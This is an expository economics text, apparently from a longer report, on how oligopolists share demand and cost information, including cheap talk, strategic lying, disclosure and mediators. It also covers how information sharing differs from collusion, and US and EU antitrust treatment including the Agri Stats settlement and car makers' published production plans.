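Suppose both firms in the running example have promised to announce. Firm 1 understates its signal by d, and firm 2 believes it. The estimate of demand gives each signal a weight of 1/3, and firm 2 produces 1/3 of a unit per unit of estimated demand, so it cuts its output by d/9. Firm 1 knows the true signals and expands by half of that, d/18. Its profit is still the square of its output. If the true signals average zero and d = 1, that profit rises from 11.11 to

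(10/3 + 1/18)² = 11.48

The gain of 0.37 from lying is five times what a firm earns by responding to demand when both firms are honest (0.074). Information raises profit only by helping a firm match its output to demand, whereas a lie lowers the rival's output whether demand is high or low. The gain from lying therefore depends mainly on the size of the market and hardly on how uncertain demand is. Bigger lies increase the gain until firm 2 shuts down.

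If both firms understate by one unit and each believes the other, each thinks demand is weaker than it is and produces 3.28 instead of 3.33. Each earns 11.29, more than if both had been honest, because they have accidentally moved towards the cartel's output. In the running example, honest announcements never lower average output, but an understatement does whenever a rival believes it, even if only one firm is lying.

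### Why rivals ignore unsupported reports

Firm 2 can do this arithmetic too, so it has no reason to believe firm 1. Game theorists call a message that is free and impossible to check cheap talk. Cheap talk can be informative in other settings. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that an informed sender whose interests differ from the receiver's can still reveal which of several ranges the truth lies in. This works because senders with different information want the receiver to do different things. Firm 1, however, wants firm 2 to produce as little as possible whatever signal firm 1 has received. If some message made firm 2 cut back, firm 1 would send it every month, and the message would then contain no information.

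Natarajan and colleagues model a market in which demand is either high or low and each firm gets a high or low signal of known accuracy. They prove that announcements are unrelated to signals in every pure-strategy equilibrium, because if firm 2 took reports at face value, firm 1 would do better to announce "low" after a high signal. For some parameter values, both firms would earn more if they exchanged signals honestly, so the ability to lie leaves them in a prisoner's dilemma.

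Firms also have a reason to lie about private costs, but here they claim that their costs are low so that the rival will produce less. Goltsman and Pavlov prove for a wide range of demand and cost functions that cheap talk between two such firms conveys no information, and that talking for any fixed number of rounds doesn't help. The exception is an industry where some firms have costs so high that they would shut down regardless.

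### Paying to be believed

A firm can make a claim credible by paying publicly to make it, if each claim is priced so that only a firm for which it is true would want to pay. *Information Sharing in Oligopoly: The Truth-Telling Problem* (Ziv, 1993) works this out for firms whose costs are private information. Such costs are hard to verify because no outsider audits the internal accounts that record them. A contract that punished lies might also break antitrust law.

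Stadler applies the idea to demand, but gives each firm its own demand parameter, independent of its rival's. Firm 2 then learns nothing about its own market from strong demand for firm 1, only that firm 1 will produce a lot. So these firms overstate demand, whereas firms with a common demand shock understate it.

Suppose firm i's price is a_i − q_1 − q_2, and each a_i is equally likely to be anywhere between 8 and 12. Reports are honest only if the extra payment for claiming a slightly higher a_i matches the extra profit from being believed. Under Stadler's formula, a firm reporting 8 pays nothing, one reporting 10 pays 1.78 and one reporting 12 pays 4.44. The average payment is 1.93, but honest sharing raises average profit by only 0.41, so the firms would be better off saying nothing.

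The payment depends on how far demand is above its worst level, while the gain from sharing depends on the variance of demand. Paying is therefore worthwhile only if demand is usually near its worst level and occasionally far above it. Stadler shows this for firms that set prices, and finds that their products must also be different enough.

Ziv suggests that firms could pay each other instead of burning the money. Identical firms would each expect to receive as much as they paid, which removes most of the cost, though a competition authority might object to rivals paying each other over their forecasts. None of this helps the firms in the running example, which lose by sharing honestly even when credibility is free.

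### Reports that rivals can check

Suppose that a firm can prove what it knows, so it cannot lie, but it may stay silent after seeing its signal. Okuno-Fujiwara and colleagues study this case, in which the unravelling described earlier can lead firms to reveal all their information. For example, suppose firm 1 knows θ exactly, and θ is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Firm 2 knows only these odds, and produces one third of the sum of 10 and its estimate of θ.

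1. If firm 2 treats silence as uninformative, it estimates θ at 0. Firm 1 then gains by proving that θ is −2 or −1.
2. Firm 2 works this out, so silence now suggests 0, 1 or 2, with an average of 1. Firm 1 therefore also discloses 0.
3. Silence now suggests 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so firm 1 also discloses 1.
4. Only 2 is left, and silence reveals it.

This argument requires firm 2 to be sure that firm 1 knows θ. *Information Acquisition and Strategic Disclosure in Oligopoly* (Jansen, 2008) studies firms that look for information and may fail to find it. A firm with unwelcome news can then pretend that it found nothing.

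Suppose firm 1 learns θ only half the time and cannot prove that it is ignorant. In equilibrium it discloses −2, −1 and 0 and conceals 1 and 2. When firm 1 is silent, firm 2 estimates θ at 0.43, averaging over the months when firm 1 knows nothing and those when it is concealing a 1 or 2. Because this estimate is between 0 and 1, firm 1 prefers to disclose 0 but conceal 1, and the chain of disclosure stops there. If firm 1 knows that θ is 2, it stays silent and produces 4.26 while firm 2 produces 3.48. Firm 1 then earns 18.2, compared with 16 if it had disclosed.

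The firms' outputs are then equal when firm 1 has bad news and differ when it has good news. An industry with selective disclosure should therefore show more similar outputs in slumps than in booms, which none of the models with committed announcements would predict. Jansen finds that firms can even earn more by disclosing selectively than by committing to share everything or nothing, provided the cost of acquiring information is low enough.

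Jansen and Pollak (2015), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, show that disclosing low demand and concealing high demand is always an equilibrium for two identical firms, but that it can fail when one firm is much more likely to be informed than the other. With identical goods, it is an equilibrium only if, for each firm,

(probability of low demand) × (probability that the rival is informed) × (3 − probability that the firm is informed) ≤ 2

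If demand is low with probability 0.8 and the rival is informed with probability 0.9, a firm that is informed less than 22% of the time instead discloses only high demand. Its rival probably already knows that demand is high, but expects the firm to be uninformed and cautious. The rival mainly learns from the disclosure that the firm will expand, so it produces less.

Under a rule of mutual exchange, a firm's proof reaches its rival only if both agree to swap. Natarajan and colleagues find that no equilibrium exists in which only firms with low signals offer, because a firm with a high signal would offer too. If its rival also had a high signal and refused, the rival would take the offer as a sign of weak demand without seeing the firm's actual signal. All firms may offer to swap, whatever their signals, but only if signals are accurate, high demand is unlikely beforehand and the high demand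 intercept is more than about twice the low one. This result assumes that a firm learns nothing from an unexpected refusal. If it treated a refusal as evidence of strong demand, as in the chain above, firms with high signals would have less to gain by refusing.

Firms may also be able to check reports afterwards, which can keep lies small without making firms honest. In the running example, the price and total output eventually reveal θ, so a firm can compare it with its rival's past reports. An honest signal misses θ by about one unit in a typical month. A constant understatement of one unit would stand out after about four months, when the average error would be twice its standard deviation. An understatement of a quarter of a unit would take more than five years to detect with the same confidence, and would earn the firm 0.09 a month, still more than honest firms earn from all their information.

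### Averages and intermediaries

Kirby argues that a single firm can do little to distort an aggregate. We can test this in the running example by having one of the n firms understate its signal by one unit while the others tell the truth and believe its report.

| Firms (n) | Cut in each rival's output | Gain from the lie | Gain as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.37 | 3.4% |
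| 3 | 0.063 | 0.32 | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.19 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.07 | 8.3% |

Kirby is right that each rival's response shrinks quickly as the industry grows. But a lie also misleads more rivals, and each firm earns less, so the gain from lying is a larger share of profit. The dilution argument works if lying carries a fixed penalty, such as the risk of expulsion from the association, but is otherwise weak. A published average also makes it harder to tell which member lied.

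An intermediary can encourage honesty more effectively by making what a firm learns depend on what it reports. Goltsman and Pavlov show this for private costs. In a version of their example, the price is 3 − Q, each firm's unit cost is 0 with probability 0.7 and 2 otherwise, and neither firm can produce more than 0.9 units. A low-cost firm always produces at capacity. If the firms announce their costs to each other and believe each other, a high-cost firm earns 0.035 on average by telling the truth and 0.069 by claiming low costs, because a high-cost rival then produces less.

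The firms could instead report their costs privately to an intermediary that makes an announcement only if both report high costs. A high-cost firm that lies still makes a high-cost rival produce less, but it must now choose its own output without knowing whether its rival's cost is high. It earns 0.032 by lying and still earns 0.035 by being honest. Honesty is more profitable in this example only if the probability of low costs is at least 0.63. The firms also have to trust the intermediary, but they don't need evidence or payments.

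*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to firms that set prices and have private information about their own demand. Each firm wants its rivals to charge more, but a firm with very weak demand wants this least. An intermediary can therefore elicit useful reports if and only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. This condition is harder to meet when there are more firms. Neither result covers a common demand shock, where rivals also learn about their own market from a report.

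### Correlation without honesty

Outputs depend on what firms infer from an announcement, which need not match its literal content. If firm 2 knows that firm 1 always understates by one unit, it adds the unit back, and both firms produce what they would have produced after honest reports. Natarajan and colleagues make the same point about a firm that always says "low" when it means "high" and "high" when it means "low", since its rival can still infer the true signal.

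A predictable bias like this can arise when lies are costly. Suppose that misstating a signal costs a firm half the square of the misstatement. In the running example, each firm then understates its signal by about 0.38 in an average month. Its rival corrects for this and is not misled, but if a firm stopped understating, its rival would think its signal was higher than it is. Understating costs each firm about 0.07 a month, nearly as much as it earns from responding to demand.

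The table compares this with other kinds of announcement in the running example. In the fourth row, each firm adds random noise with a variance of 1 to its signal before announcing it, and the rival knows this but cannot see the noise.

| Announcements | Average output of firms 1 and 2 | Correlation of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 3.33 and 3.33 | 1 |
| Both understate by a known amount | 3.33 and 3.33 | 1 |
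| Firm 1 understates by 1 and firm 2 believes it | 3.39 and 3.22 | 1 |
| Both add noise | 3.33 and 3.33 | 0.78 |
| Announcements unrelated to signals | 3.33 and 3.33 | 0.50 |

In the third row, firm 1 deceives its rival every month, yet the correlation is still 1 because a constant lie changes the level of output but not how it varies from month to month. Perfectly correlated outputs are therefore not evidence that firms have been honest with each other. A low correlation doesn't prove dishonesty either, because honest firms that announce only part of what they know could also produce it.

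### Announcing output instead of demand

Firms, including some car makers, also announce how much they plan to produce. They have an incentive to exaggerate, because a rival that expects a large output will cut its own. A firm reporting on demand has the opposite incentive, to sound pessimistic.

Corona and Nan (2013), in *Preannouncing competitive decisions in oligopoly markets*, find that when demand uncertainty is low, both firms announce plans and overstate them. They also produce more than they would without announcements. Under quantity competition this lowers their profits, and both would stay silent if they could commit to doing so.

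A simplified version of the running example, with known demand, gives the same pattern. Suppose a firm that departs from its announced plan pays half the square of the difference, for instance because it has already hired staff or disappointed investors. If neither firm announces, each produces 3.33 and earns 11.11. If only firm 1 announces, it plans 4.62, produces 3.85 and earns 11.54, while firm 2 earns 9.47. If both announce, each plans 3.91, produces 3.48 and earns 10.49. Each firm therefore earns more by announcing, whether or not the other does, but both earn less when both announce than when neither does.

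Corona and Nan also find that output first rises and then falls as announcements become more credible, and the simplified version shows why. If departing from a plan costs nothing, rivals ignore the plan. If departing is very expensive, firms announce only what they intend to produce. Output is highest in between, where firms exaggerate their plans but the cost of departing from them leads firms to produce part of the extra amount.

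Plans are harder to interpret when the announcing firm also knows more about demand. In Matsuno (2024), *Disclosure, Signaling, and First-Mover (Dis)advantage*, a leader sees a demand signal that it cannot prove, and commits to an output that it may disclose to a follower. Disclosing a large output deters the follower from producing, but it also suggests that demand is strong, which encourages the follower to produce more.

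With two differentiated goods, γ = 1/2, average demand and a leader that knows θ exactly, the leader would produce 4.29 and earn 16.07 if the follower also knew θ. When the follower has to infer θ from the leader's plan, the leader produces only 2.86, to avoid suggesting that demand is strong. The leader then earns 14.29 and the follower earns 18.37. Each would earn 16 if both knew θ and chose their outputs at the same time.

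Matsuno finds that a leader free to conceal its plan discloses it only when its demand signal is low enough, and does so less often as the two products become closer substitutes.

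## How shared information differs from collusion

Firms that announce demand signals or output plans still choose their own output. Under collusion, an agreement or a threat removes that choice. Clarke describes collusion as two steps, in which firms pool their estimates and then jointly restrict output. Announcing signals completes only the first step.

### The same pool with and without a cartel

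Suppose both firms in the running example have announced their signals and estimate the demand shock at μ. Competing firms produce 2(10 + μ)/3 in total. A cartel would maximise joint profit by producing (10 + μ)/2 in total, which the table splits equally between the firms.

| | Competing firms | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Average total output | 6.67 | 5.00 |
| Rise in total output per unit of μ | 0.67 | 0.50 |
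| Correlation between the firms' outputs | 1 | 1 |
| Average price | 3.33 | 5.00 |
| Standard deviation of price | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Average profit per firm | 11.19 | 12.58 |

The correlation is 1 in both columns, so co-movement doesn't distinguish a cartel from competing firms that share information honestly. Average output does distinguish them, because a cartel lowers it and sharing leaves it unchanged. A cartel also expands output less when demand looks strong, because it takes into account how one firm's extra output reduces the other's revenue, which competing firms ignore.

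A cartel's outputs may even be less correlated than those of competing firms that share information. Suppose the two firms share nothing but agree that each will produce 2.5 + s_i/6, where s_i is its own signal. Their total is then 5 + (s_1 + s_2)/6, the same output that a cartel with pooled signals would choose, and average profits are also the same. The correlation between the firms' outputs is only 0.5. Total profit doesn't depend on which firm makes the extra units because unit costs are constant, so Clarke's first step is not strictly necessary here. But a firm that receives a signal of 0 could produce 2.83 and claim its signal was 2, and its partner could not prove otherwise.

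### What an outsider would need to know

Kirby suggests that the mean and variance of output might serve as a test for collusion. An investigator using this test would also need to know costs and demand.

Suppose total output averages 5, the price averages 7 and the demand intercept is 12. If the unit cost is 2, the firms are acting as a cartel. If the unit cost is 4.5, two competing firms would produce the same amount at the same price. Distinguishing the two cases from these averages therefore requires knowing the unit cost, and firms under investigation have a strong incentive to report a high one.

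The response to news doesn't depend on the level of a constant unit cost, which makes it the more attractive test. But it does depend on the slope of demand, b. Competing firms raise total output by 2/(3b) for each unit of μ, while a cartel raises it by 1/(2b). An investigator who believes the slope is 1 when it is 4/3 will mistake competition for a cartel.

The investigator also needs the pooled signals, because comparing output with what demand later turned out to be can mislead. In the running example, the cartel's output rises by 1/3 on average for each unit of θ, and so does the total output of two competing firms with noisier signals (an error variance of 2). Competition and collusion are easier to tell apart when there are more firms, since five competing firms would raise output by 5/6 of a unit for each unit of μ, while a cartel of five would raise it by only 1/2.

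### Welfare, and the case for a ban

Clarke ranks sharing followed by competition as best for buyers and for society as a whole, competition with private information as second best, and sharing followed by a cartel as worst. Firms rank them in the reverse order, except in the few duopolies mentioned earlier, where one firm could afford to buy the other's information.

| | Consumer surplus | Profits of both firms | Total |
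|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing and competition | 22.370 | 22.370 | 44.741 |
| Private information and competition | 22.342 | 22.382 | 44.724 |
| Sharing and a cartel | 12.583 | 25.167 | 37.750 |

Clarke concludes that society faces a dilemma, because the information that helps competing firms serve the market also makes a cartel easier to form. If the authorities doubt that they can suppress cartels once firms share information, a ban on sharing may be the safer second-best policy.

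The sizes of the welfare effects matter more than their ranking. In the running example, sharing adds 0.016 to total surplus if the firms go on competing and subtracts about 7 if they form a cartel. A ban on sharing is therefore the better policy if sharing raises the probability of a cartel by more than about one in 430. If the standard deviations of the shock and the noise both tripled, the threshold would be about one in 50. Clarke's formulas don't show this because he sets average demand to zero to simplify the notation, which removes the ordinary monopoly loss and leaves only the part of surplus that comes from responding to news.

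### Is industry-wide sharing evidence of a cartel?

Clarke goes further and says that bodies such as trade associations "can be considered prima facie evidence" of illegal cooperation, meaning evidence that suffices unless the firms rebut it.

1. Firms pool their information only if each expects to gain by it.
2. If the firms compete after pooling, they cannot all gain.
3. If they restrict output together after pooling, they can all gain.
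4. Every firm in the industry is pooling, and nobody is paying anyone else to do so.
5. The firms must therefore be restricting output.

Kirby disputes premise 2, the no-sharing theorem. If marginal costs rise steeply enough, firms profit from sharing information even when they don't collude, so the existence of a trade association does not by itself prove collusion. Kirby concedes that Clarke might be right where marginal costs are nearly constant. The other exceptions from earlier sections, such as differentiated goods and rare shocks that some firms miss, weaken premise 2 in the same way.

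Premise 1 is weaker than it looks. A reciprocal pool can persist even when all its members would be better off without it, as in the five-firm example. A firm may also accept a small loss from sharing in exchange for the association's lobbying or annual conference.

Premise 3 still holds, but Clarke adds a condition. If the cartel divides profits equally, a firm with much better information than its rivals might prefer to stay out, so cartels should form only among firms that are about equally well informed. This condition again depends on setting average demand to zero. In the running example, a firm that knows θ exactly and faces a rival that knows nothing earns 11.36 by competing and 12.63 as an equal partner in a cartel, so it would join.

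Kirby surveyed 64 trade associations and found that 24 ran an information exchange, eight of which restricted the results to participants. If Clarke's inference were right, more than a third of these associations would be under suspicion. A weaker version is reasonable, because a cartel always gains from sharing information while competing firms gain only sometimes. Finding an exchange should therefore raise an investigator's suspicion somewhat, but how much depends on costs and products that the investigator would have to study anyway.

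### How information helps a cartel last

Pooling signals helps a cartel agree on what to do. Clarke imagines a cartel trying to set quotas when some members believe that demand is shrinking by 5% and others believe it is growing by 20%. In the running example, a firm with a signal of 2 would want the cartel to produce 5.5 and one with a signal of −2 would want 4.5. If they pool their signals, both want 5.

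Colluding firms have trouble detecting cheating, because a firm whose sales fall cannot easily tell a weak market from a partner who has secretly cut prices or expanded output. George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) treats this as the central difficulty of cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study firms that see the market price but not one another's output. The firms restrict output until the price falls below a trigger level, then return to Cournot output for a set time before restricting it again. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, but a large enough drop in demand still sets off a price war, because firms would have a reason to cheat if low prices went unpunished.

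A version of the running example shows how much pooled signals help firms collude. Suppose the firms choose output once a year, value next year's profit at 90% of this year's, and return to competition permanently if the price falls below the trigger, which is the harshest threat of this kind. Suppose also that the forecast is average every year, which simplifies the calculation. If the firms know nothing about the demand shock, the lowest total output they can sustain is 6.66, compared with 6.67 under competition. Cheating is so hard to distinguish from a demand shock that the cartel achieves almost nothing.

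If the two firms pool two signals and adjust the trigger to the forecast, the unexplained part of the price has a standard deviation of 0.58 instead of 1, and they can hold total output down to about 5.25. A forecast as informative as three signals would let them reach the monopoly output of 5. The agreement is still fragile, because at these outputs the price falls below the trigger in 18% of years even though both firms have kept their promises.

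This is the main reason an authority might worry about demand forecasts that contain nothing about prices or plans. The quality of the forecast does not affect the average output of competing firms, but here it does affect the average output of a cartel.

In both of these models the firms observe a market price. Awaya and Krishna (2016) study Stigler's harder case, in which each firm sees its own sales but not its rivals' prices or sales. The firms tell one another how much they have sold, and nobody can check the reports. Such reports are uninformative when firms meet only once, as the previous section explained. In a lasting relationship they can help firms collude, because the firms' sales are closely related as long as both charge the agreed price. A firm that secretly undercuts its partner breaks this relation and can no longer predict what the partner will report.

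Suppose that sales are either high or low, and that two firms' sales match in 90% of months when both are honest but only in 50% of months after one has cut its price. The cheater can lie about its own sales, but it has to guess what the other firm will report, and it guesses wrong half the time. If mismatched reports make a price war likely, cheating costs more than it earns. Awaya and Krishna give conditions under which firms that talk come close to the monopoly outcome, while firms that do not talk always fall short of it by some fixed amount.

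### When a cartel does better knowing less

More information can also weaken a cartel. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018), Sugaya and Wolitzky note that some real cartels worked to hide members' sales from one another. Their explanation is that a member can also use information to see when and where cheating would be most profitable.

Sharing demand information can make collusion harder to sustain. Suppose two firms have divided the market, so that each sells only in its home region. Buyers in each region want 15 units in a good month and 5 in a bad one, at any price up to 1. Good and bad months are equally likely, and production is free. A firm can invade its rival's region by charging slightly less, but the rival notices, and from then on competition drives both firms' profits to zero. If a firm cannot see demand in the other region, it expects to gain 10 by invading and to lose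 10 in every later month, so it stays at home if it values next month's profit at 50% or more of this month's. If the firms exchange demand reports, each can invade when the other region is having a good month and gain 15. The cartel then holds only if firms value next month's profit at 60% or more of this month's.

The same thing happens in the running example. A cartel member that cheats gains (10 + μ)²/64, which is 1.56 at an average forecast and 1.89 when μ is 1, while the future profit it puts at risk is the same either way. So the pool makes cheating easier to detect, but it also lets firms see in which years cheating is most tempting. Which effect is larger depends on the market. Where firms share one market and see a common price, as in the example above, the detection effect is large. Where they have divided territories and each would notice an invasion at once, better information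 adds little to detection, and the cartel may do better if firms keep their information private.

### How American courts have drawn the line

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic American competition statute, prohibits contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court first applied it to the exchange of statistics in *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921). Hardwood producers had sent their association detailed reports of sales, prices and stocks. The association circulated these reports to all of them and warned them in letters and meetings against overproducing. The Court found a violation. Justices Holmes and Brandeis dissented, and the law review note *Antitrust Implications of the Exchange of Price Information Among Competitors* quotes Holmes's view that "the ideal of commerce was an intelligent interchange made with full knowledge". This resembles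 the argument for sharing in Clarke's welfare ranking.

In *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed an association to circulate average costs and anonymous figures on past sales. It also cleared the cement makers in *Cement Mfrs Protective Ass v. United States* (1925), although they had exchanged details of contracts with particular customers. A lower court had found that the exchange limited production and tended to make prices uniform. The Supreme Court accepted that the firms were protecting themselves against contractors who tried to get extra cement at a low price by ordering more than a job needed.

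In *United States v. Container Corp* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court condemned an exchange of price information among competitors, though it noted that they had not agreed to stick to a price schedule. The defendants shipped about 90% of the cardboard boxes made in the southeastern United States. On request, each would tell a competitor the latest price it had charged or quoted to a particular customer. The Court held that the exchange stabilised prices and so chilled competition. The industry did not look much like a successful cartel, since entry was easy, new firms and plants kept arriving, and prices had been drifting down. In *United States v. Container Corp. of America, et al* (1970), the U.S. District Court, M.D. North Carolina, then barred the firms from exchanging prices to identified customers with the purpose or effect of stabilising prices.

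"Stabilising" prices here means keeping them from falling under competitive pressure, not reducing how much they vary. Steady prices are not a sign of collusion in the running example. Pooling makes the price slightly steadier when the firms compete, and the cartel's price varies more than the competitive price does with or without pooling.

The distinction in these cases is between facts about the market, such as average costs and past totals, and facts about what a rival is doing, such as the price a named rival quoted to a named customer last week. In the theory, a demand signal is purely a fact about the market. Few real exchanges contain only such facts, because a firm usually estimates demand from its own orders and sales.

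### The European guidelines of 2023

European law requires each firm to decide its own conduct independently. Under the European Commission's (2023) guidelines, a firm may still adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or seem likely to do. An exchange of information breaks the law only if it forms part of an agreement or a "concerted practice", in which firms knowingly coordinate instead of facing the risks of competition.

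One firm's disclosure can be enough for a concerted practice. The law presumes that a rival that hears the disclosure and stays in the market will act on it, unless the rival publicly objects or reports it. According to the European Commission, disclosing false information is still risky because it can influence competitors, as in the earlier example of a lie that a rival believes.

The Commission treats some information exchanges as restrictions "by object", meaning that it considers them harmful enough that it need not prove any effect. Its examples include exchanges of current and future prices, production capacities, and firms' forecasts of current and future demand. The theory concerns the sharing of such demand forecasts, which raises total surplus in the running example as long as firms keep competing. The Commission bases its demand-forecast example on a court judgment involving Samsung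 SDI, which concerned a cartel of cathode-ray-tube makers, and stresses that each case depends on the content, purpose and context of the exchange. Even so, a firm that relied on Kirby's article to justify sending its demand forecast to competitors would be taking a serious legal risk in Europe.

Aggregated figures are much safer. The Commission accepts that a trade association can help both firms and customers by publishing industry totals for sales, capacity and input costs. In a very tight and stable oligopoly, however, learning from the totals that somebody has broken the agreement may be enough to sustain collusion. With two firms, each can work out the other's output from the total. If a firm produced 2.5 and the industry produced 6.25, it knows that the other produced 3.75.

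Old figures are also safer to share, and in past cases the Commission has treated company data more than a year old as historical. But age may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. Suppose cheating in the running example's cartel is always discovered after a delay, and the firms then compete permanently. If they discount profits by 1% a month, the cartel survives a delay of up to five years. Real cartels discount future profits more heavily, but a delay of a few months would matter little to patient firms.

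### Announcements in public

A firm can also publish its information, in a press release or on a call with investors. In the theory, this has the same effect on output as a private exchange among all the firms, since buyers in the model pay whatever price clears the market. But real buyers shop around and bargain, and published information can help them do it, which is a reason for the law to treat the two differently. The Commission's standard example is a petrol station that displays its prices, where both competitors and drivers can see them.

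Publishing information does not protect a firm if the message is meant for competitors. The Commission looks at whether customers can use the information and whether it commits the firm to anything. In one of its examples, four suppliers with 70% of a market announce prices months ahead, keep revising them, and comment on how the others should revise theirs. The Commission considers this likely to be a restriction by object, even though the suppliers say they are informing investors. A firm may mention at a trade meeting that everyone's supplies are getting more expensive, but it should not say how it will respond, and especially not that it will raise prices if its rivals do.

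A firm sharing demand news has much more room to say "we expect a weak market next year" than "we will cut production if others do", because the first statement is about the state of demand, θ, and the second is about strategy. The distinction quickly becomes unclear in a market with few sellers, where rivals can infer a firm's output from its forecast of weak demand.

The Commission also suggests that competing firms normally have no incentive to publish commercially sensitive information, so publishing it may cast doubt on how competitive the market is. The theory of voluntary disclosure does not support this as a general rule, because a firm with a bad demand signal gains by publishing it even without collusion.

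In 2009 the chief executive of Sanderson Farms, an American chicken producer, told investors that "it makes no sense for us to ramp up" production, citing private industry data which suggested that competitors would not expand either. Under quantity competition, a firm that learns its rivals will hold back should want to produce more. The executive's reasoning makes sense if it rested on the innocent inference that rivals were holding back because demand was weak, or if each firm was holding back on the understanding that the others would too.

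### The American position in 2026

The data came from Agri Stats, a company that collected figures from competing chicken, pork and turkey processors. The US government sued it in 2023, and the complaint appears in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026). Agri Stats took the data directly from processors' accounting systems, audited them, and sent back detailed reports that were often only a week or so old. Under its "give-to-get" policy, a strict form of reciprocal access, a processor had to supply complete data to receive the reports. The audits also solved the problem of false reports discussed in the previous section. The government argued that this increased the harm to competition, because distrust normally makes it difficult for competitors to coordinate.

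According to the government, such exchanges soften competition even without an agreement, because a firm may not bother to cut its price if it knows rivals will see and match the cut. They also help a cartel detect and punish cheats, and make a future cartel easier to start. The government's economist estimated that prices fell by up to 14.7% for pork and 13.6% for turkey after the reports stopped. Ending an honest pool of demand signals would not cause such a fall, because pooling leaves the average price unchanged. But Agri Stats had suspended the reports because of private lawsuits, and processors facing those lawsuits may have changed other behaviour at the same time.

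According to the law firm WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), Agri Stats argued that there was no evidence of market-wide price rises or output cuts, and that its reports resembled ordinary benchmarking studies. The court refused to dismiss the case on those grounds. The parties settled in May 2026, shortly before trial was due to start, so no court weighed the evidence at trial.

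The proposed settlement bans the sales reports and most data on individual companies and plants. The remaining figures must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days old where they reflect production decisions, and Agri Stats must offer most of them for sale to anyone. The judgment still needs the court's approval after a public comment period, but a court order has required Agri Stats to follow its terms since May.

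Agri Stats refused to sell its reports to grocers and restaurants, and the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division called this kind of refusal "a significant red flag". The theory partly supports that view. Firms that do not collude may need to exclude rivals that contribute nothing, but in the model they gain nothing by excluding customers, who produce no competing output. Outside the model, excluding customers gives sellers a bargaining advantage, which hurts buyers whether or not the sellers collude.

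Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, told Agri-Pulse in *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting* that the settlement does not restrict data that processors publish themselves, and he thinks it therefore encourages them to publish more. Grocers would at least see those figures too, but processors could still monitor one another as well as before.

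Private suits also continue. Law360's *Tyson Must Face Turkey Buyers' Claims In Price-Fixing Suit* reports an October 2026 ruling that lets some buyers take claims against Tyson and one other company to trial, while other defendants won without a trial.

American firms that want to exchange information honestly now have little official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) once accepted surveys in health care if a third party ran them, the data were over three months old, and each figure covered at least five providers, none with more than a quarter of the total. By comparison, the Agri Stats settlement allows figures covering three processors, one of which may account for up to 70%. The Justice Department withdrew the health care policy in February 2023 and the FTC did so in July, according to Mondaq's *The FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment on Antitrust Guidance*.

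In December 2024 the DOJ and FTC also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, they said the guidelines were no longer reliable for modern markets. The FTC's current chairman has criticized the withdrawal for leaving businesses "in the dark", and in February 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on a replacement. The revision was still in progress on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

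Under the case law in both America and Europe, average figures from many firms, published after a delay, remain the safest kind of information for firms to exchange. They are also among the least useful to a firm choosing next month's output.

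## What industries and laboratory markets show

When competitors' outputs move together, the firms may be responding to shared news about demand, misleading one another with distorted announcements, or colluding. The running example suggests looking at how one firm responds to another's plans. Suppose firm 1 publishes its planned output and firm 2 believes it. For each extra unit in the plan, firm 2 raises its output by half a unit if the increase comes from good news about demand, but cuts its output by half a unit if the increase comes from a fall in firm 1's costs.

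We can therefore tell demand news from cost news by the direction of the response, but we need the level of average output to tell competition from collusion, as the last section explained.

### Car makers' production plans

Since before 1965, the trade journal *Ward's Automotive Reports* has published how many cars each large American maker plans to build, up to six months ahead, with revisions as the production month approaches. Doyle and Snyder (1999), in *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry*, asked whether rivals react to these plans. They collected nearly 7,000 plans from General Motors (GM), Ford, Chrysler and American Motors for 1965–95 and matched them with actual production. They then estimated how a firm's next plan depends on its rivals' latest plans, holding all earlier plans fixed to isolate the effect of new information.

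Rival carmakers' production plans mostly moved in the same direction. When Ford's first plan for a month was 1,000 cars higher, GM raised its second plan by 196 cars. Ford responded to GM and Chrysler, and Chrysler to Ford, but GM and Chrysler did not respond to each other. Ford's actual production also rose by 86 cars for every extra 1,000 in the plan that GM published about a month ahead.

These responses are modest. GM is about twice Ford's size, so a 1% increase in Ford's first plan raised GM's by only about 0.1%, compared with 0.5% in the running example. The firms in the example sell identical goods, and Doyle and Snyder suspect that car makers respond less to rivals whose cars are less like their own.

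A strike at Ford cuts Ford's output but is not a sign of weak demand for cars. By the paper's estimates, a strike that reduced Ford's output by 100,000 cars in a month raised GM's by about 33,000. GM cut its output, however, when Ford announced a low production plan without a strike. We would expect this difference if car makers treat one another's plans as news about demand.

The size of the strike effect is less reliable than its direction. The estimate uses the logarithm of the cars lost, which implies implausibly large effects for small strikes. By this formula, a strike in which Ford lost only 10,000 cars would have raised GM's output by 17,000.

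Actual production also fell short of the plans, by 5.8% on average and by 8.6% when the firm had published the plan at least 70 days before the end of the month. Strikes, bad weather and parts shortages, which reduce output without warning while few surprises raise it, are a likelier explanation than deliberate exaggeration. Exaggerating a plan makes sense if it persuades rivals to produce less, but higher plans led rivals to produce more, so a car maker that wanted to mislead them would have done better to understate its plans. Because the shortfall was regular, rivals could allow for it.

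The weakest point is timing. If all firms learn the same news about demand, but some learn it a few weeks later, their plans will follow one another even if nobody reads the journal. Doyle and Snyder reply that the responses often run both ways, as between GM and Ford, so one firm always hearing news first cannot explain the pattern. But GM might hear some news first and Ford other news, which would also produce responses in both directions.

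The paper also acknowledges that it cannot rule out collusion, since firms maximising joint profit would respond to news in the same direction. It cannot show how the announcements affected average output, because the car makers published plans throughout the period.

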